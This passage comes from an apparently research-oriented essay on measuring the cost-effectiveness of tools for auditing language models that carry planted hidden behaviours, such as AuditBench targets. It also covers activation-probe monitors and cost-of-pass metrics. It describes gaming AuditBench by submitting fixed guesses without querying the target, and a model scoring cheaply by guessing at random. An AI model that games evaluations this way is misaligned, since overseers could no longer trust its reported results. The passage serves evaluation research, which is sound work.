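A is therefore best if a discovery is worth less than \$6,000, B between \$6,000 and \$40,000, and C above that. Below \$1,667, even A costs more than it brings in. These thresholds are the extra costs per extra success in the table, so researchers can report them without knowing $V$. Readers then only have to decide whether a discovery is worth more or less to them than each threshold.

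Thresholds calculated from a benchmark like AuditBench should be adjusted for real audits, because every target in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, while many real models may have nothing comparable to find. If only 5% of real models have such a behaviour, an audit succeeds a twentieth as often and all the thresholds are 20 times higher. B is then worth choosing over A only if a discovery is worth more than \$120,000, and C over B only if it is worth more than \$800,000.

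### Tools that no other tool beats

A tool that needs a smaller budget than another and succeeds more often is the better choice, whatever a discovery is worth. The tools that remain after removing every tool beaten in this way form the *Pareto frontier*. A, B and C are all on it, since each needs a larger budget than the last and succeeds more often.

*Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) reports a case where one tool beat another on both success rate and cost, though its agents look for glitches in virtual worlds instead of hidden behaviours in models. A team of six exploring agents succeeded on 55.9% of tasks at \$0.69 per task, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.3% at \$2.96, so the team is the better choice of the two at any value of $V$. A version with one explorer succeeded on 35.8% at \$0.19. It has a lower cost per success than the team, but the team is the better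 choice if finding a glitch is worth more than about \$2.50.

A tool can also be worse than a mixture of two others. Suppose tool D costs \$5,000 and succeeds 58% of the time. None of the other three tools beats it on both cost and success rate, but using C for three audits in eight and B for the rest also costs \$5,000 on average and succeeds 62.5% of the time. D therefore never has the highest net benefit, whatever a discovery is worth. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) leaves such options off the frontier for this reason.

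*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) drew these frontiers for nine models on nine benchmarks, using 21,730 agent runs. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. The results also depended on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in dollars, and for three when it was measured in tokens.

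### Averaging over budgets

The measures so far use one cost and one success rate per tool. If a study has a whole success curve $S(b)$, it can report the area under the curve up to a budget limit $L$, divided by $L$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\int_0^L S(b)\,db$$

This measure is the average chance of success for an auditor who is equally likely to have any budget up to $L$. In the earlier worked example, with setup included, questioning averages 43.8% and the SAE 41.0% for budgets up to 40 hours. For budgets up to 60 hours, the SAE averages 53.4% and questioning 45.8%.

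Researchers should choose $L$ before they see the results. An auditor who knows the budget does not need the average and should compare the curves at that budget.

### When failures repeat

Expected cost per success can be badly wrong when a tool fails on the same behaviours every time. Tool A's 30% success rate could mean that each audit has a 30% chance of finding any given behaviour, so ten attempts would cost \$5,000 and succeed 97% of the time. It could also mean that A always finds 30% of behaviours and can't detect the others, so ten attempts would still succeed only 30% of the time. The formula gives \$1,667 in both cases, even though in the second case A couldn't find the other 70% of behaviours however much was spent.

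A tool's success rate can differ widely between behaviours. AuditBench's default agent found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Averaging these two success rates gives 50%, which would suggest two runs per success. Averaging the expected number of runs per success instead, 1.07 for the first behaviour and 16 for the second, gives 8.5.

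Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, avoid this error by calculating $c/p$ for each problem separately. If a model never solves a problem, the cost of solving that problem with the model is infinite. But they assume that the user can hire a human expert instead, so no problem costs more than the expert's fee. They tested ten language models on six sets of problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

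On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the small model Llama 3.1 8B cost \$15.33 per problem including the expert's fees, compared with \$2.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Llama solved 12.5% of the problems at about a fiftieth of a cent per attempt, while o3-mini solved 77%. Dividing average cost per attempt by average success rate would make Llama appear more than ten times cheaper per solution, even though it never solved most of the problems.

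Measuring cost per correct answer changed other rankings too. On a test of social bias, OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate of the ten models, at 95%, but had the highest cost per correct answer, about seven times that of GPT-4o. On two-digit addition, Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate, at 89%, but the cheapest per correct answer.

The expert's wage can also change the ranking. Erol and colleagues found that, on a set of difficult science questions, o1 had a slightly lower cost than o3-mini at American wages and a slightly higher cost at Indian wages. For an audit, the equivalent of the expert might be a more thorough tool or a human team, and the evaluator has to specify which one and its price.

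Researchers have since used cost-of-pass for agents, including in *Efficient Agents* (2025) and *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The measure suits coding better than auditing because tests can usually confirm that a coding solution works.

### Adding the cost of false alarms

A cheap model that guesses at random can have a very low cost per success. Erol and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On the science questions, this cost about \$0.0002 per correct answer, compared with \$8.07 for the best real attempt.

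AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a similar trick would work there. An agent that somehow knew the 14 possible behaviours could submit the same ten guesses every time, without asking the target anything, and succeed in 71% of runs.

In practice, somebody has to check every wrong report. If a tool makes $n$ false reports per audit on average and each costs $f$ to check, its net benefit is

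$$Vp - c - fn$$

Suppose checking a false report costs \$500, and A makes five false reports per audit, B one and C two. The full costs are then \$3,000 for A, \$2,500 for B and \$11,000 for C. B now costs less than A and succeeds more often. The auditor should use B if a discovery is worth between 2,500 / 0.55 ≈ \$4,500 and 8,500 / 0.20 = \$42,500, and C if it is worth more.

A false report that nobody catches can do far more harm, for example by delaying the release of a harmless model, so a measure of success should penalize such errors separately. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem in agent benchmarks, which give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

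Kramár and colleagues weighted errors when they compared ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real prompts are harmless. One probe had the lowest or joint lowest share of missed attacks on four of the five attack sets. But it flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts and came second to last of 16 classifiers on the weighted score.

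### Trying the cheap tool first

Auditors can often do better by combining tools than by choosing one. Suppose they use A first and pay for C only if A fails, which happens 70% of the time. The average cost is

$$500 + 0.7 \times 10{,}000 = 7{,}500$$

If the two tools' failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.25 = 82.5\%$$

This combination beats C alone on both cost and success. If C finds everything that A finds, the chance of success is only 75%, the same as for C alone, but the audit still costs \$2,500 less. Adding B reduces the cost further:

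| Plan | C finds all that B finds, and B all that A finds | Unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 75% for \$10,000 | 75% for \$10,000 |
| A, then C | 75% for \$7,500 | 82.5% for \$7,500 |
| B, then C | 75% for \$6,500 | 88.8% for \$6,500 |
| A, then B, then C | 75% for \$6,400 | 92.1% for \$5,050 |

Using the tools in sequence also changes the point at which C is worth using. Of every 100 behaviours in the middle column, A and B both miss 45, and C finds 20 of those. Once the cheaper tools have failed, C therefore has a 44% chance of success. It costs \$10,000, so it is worth using if a discovery is worth more than \$22,500. That threshold was \$40,000 when the auditor could use only one tool.

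Trying a cheap tool before an expensive one saves money only if you can tell when the cheap one has failed. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on 164 short programming problems. They started with a cheap language model and moved to a more expensive one only if the code failed the tests supplied with the problem. This was more accurate than an elaborate debugging agent that used GPT-3.5, and cost less than half as much.

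An audit has no such tests. Suppose half of A's failures are wrong answers convincing enough that the auditors accept them and stop. C then runs in only 35% of audits. The average cost drops to \$4,000, but even if C can find everything A finds, the chance of success drops to 52.5%, well below that of C alone.

Setup costs can also remove most of the savings from using A first. If \$8,000 of C's \$10,000 is its share of an SAE that the laboratory has already trained, using A first saves only part of the other \$2,000. Using A and then C costs 8,000 + 500 + 0.7 × 2,000 = \$9,900, which is \$100 less than C alone.

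Interpretability researchers have used the same idea for monitoring. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first work to combine activation probes with language models in this way. Kramár and colleagues tested a version in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the wide error bars overlap. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour, however, has no labelled examples for working out when the cheaper tool is unreliable.

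### Cost in interpretability comparisons

Among the main studies discussed so far, the cost-error plots by Kramár and colleagues come closest to these measures. Sheshadri and colleagues rank tools by success at a fixed token limit, and Kempf and colleagues score the quality of hypotheses. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues measure uplift. None of these three tool comparisons combines success and cost in one score.

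Some of the results would be easy to convert into measures that include cost. The white-box tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested gave no uplift, so any tool that adds cost is worse than going without it on that task, and its extra cost per extra success is infinite. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports a similar tie between an agent that made 14.2 tool calls for each model component it studied and a system that analysed each component in one step. The agent almost certainly costs more, which would make the simpler system more cost-effective.

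Other studies report resource use alongside quality. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compared collections of text using either SAE features or a language model. The SAE method found larger differences and used between an eighth and half as many tokens, partly because the team could reuse features across comparisons. But the token count leaves out most of the setup, because the SAE was already public and most of its features already had labels.

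*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports the cost of more careful feature labels. Using an agent to test and revise each label costs 34 times as much as writing the label once, but still only \$0.006 per feature with the small model GPT-4o mini. Labelling all 131,072 features of the SAE priced earlier would cost about \$790. To decide whether to pay this, an auditor would need to know how many more audits succeed with the better labels.

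### Uncertainty

If the cost of an audit is known exactly, an interval for $p$ converts directly into one for $c/p$. The upper end for $p$ gives the lower end for the cost per success, and the other way round. Suppose each of the three tools has been through only 20 audits:

| Tool | Successes | 95% interval for $p$ | 95% interval for $c/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% | \$960 to \$3,400 |
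| B | 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% | \$2,700 to \$5,800 |
| C | 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | \$11,300 to \$18,800 |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. The intervals for cost are lopsided because $1/p$ grows quickly as $p$ approaches zero. If A had failed all 20 times, its estimated cost per success would be infinite, but the data would still be compatible with a cost as low as \$3,100.

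Extra cost per extra success is even less certain, because its denominator is the difference between two uncertain numbers. With 20 audits per tool, B's lead over A could be anywhere from −5 to 55 percentage points. The threshold for choosing B could therefore be as low as \$2,700, or B might be no better than A. With 200 audits per tool, the threshold lies between about \$4,400 and \$9,600.

In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 of 75 healthcare tasks for \$136, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for \$354. Each extra success with Opus therefore cost about \$44. But if the two sets of results were independent, the figure could be as low as \$13, or Opus might not be better than Sonnet. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably give a narrower range.

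When costs vary between audits, researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a measure. They draw a random sample from the original audits, with repeats allowed, recalculate the measure, and do this thousands of times. They have to keep each audit's cost and result together, because failed audits often run longer.

A bootstrap interval for cost can be misleading when there are few attempts per behaviour. On the science questions, Erol and colleagues estimated a cost of \$18.58 for Llama 3.1 8B, but their bootstrap interval of \$23.11 to \$28.09 lies entirely above that estimate, probably because the model solved some questions only once in eight attempts. For such a question, about a third of the bootstrap samples leave out the one success, which raises the estimated cost to the expert's fee. Resampling cannot offset this by adding successes on questions the model never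 solved. A benchmark with 16 runs per target has less of this problem, but would still have it for a behaviour that an agent found only once.

### What a study should publish

Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024 that agent evaluations publish token counts as well as dollars, and built a web page where readers could enter current prices. A comparison of interpretability tools needs to publish somewhat more:

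- **The result and cost of every audit**, with the target it examined. Averages don't show whether a tool keeps failing on the same behaviours, or whether a second tool would have found what the first one missed. *Prefix Executability* (2026) also warns that one run per task can't show how much results vary between runs.
- **The quantities behind each cost**: analyst hours, processor hours by type, and tokens for every model involved, including helpers and judges. Cached tokens need a separate count. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), the same work cost \$2.03 with caching and would have cost about \$8.30 without it.
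- **Setup and development as separate items**, so that readers can divide the setup by the number of audits they expect to run.
- **The number of false reports**, and how long people took to reject them.
- **Results at several budgets.** *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of agent evaluation, recommends this and advises researchers to report the raw figures before combining them.
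- **The prices used, their date, and anything left out.** *HealthAgentBench*, for example, states that its costs exclude judges, infrastructure and discarded attempts.

With these figures, a reader can update the comparison when prices change. Suppose \$5,000 of C's cost is language model fees, and the model's price falls by 80%, as the price of OpenAI's o3 did after its release. C then costs \$6,000. If B's cost stays the same, the discovery value above which C is the better choice falls from \$40,000 to \$20,000.
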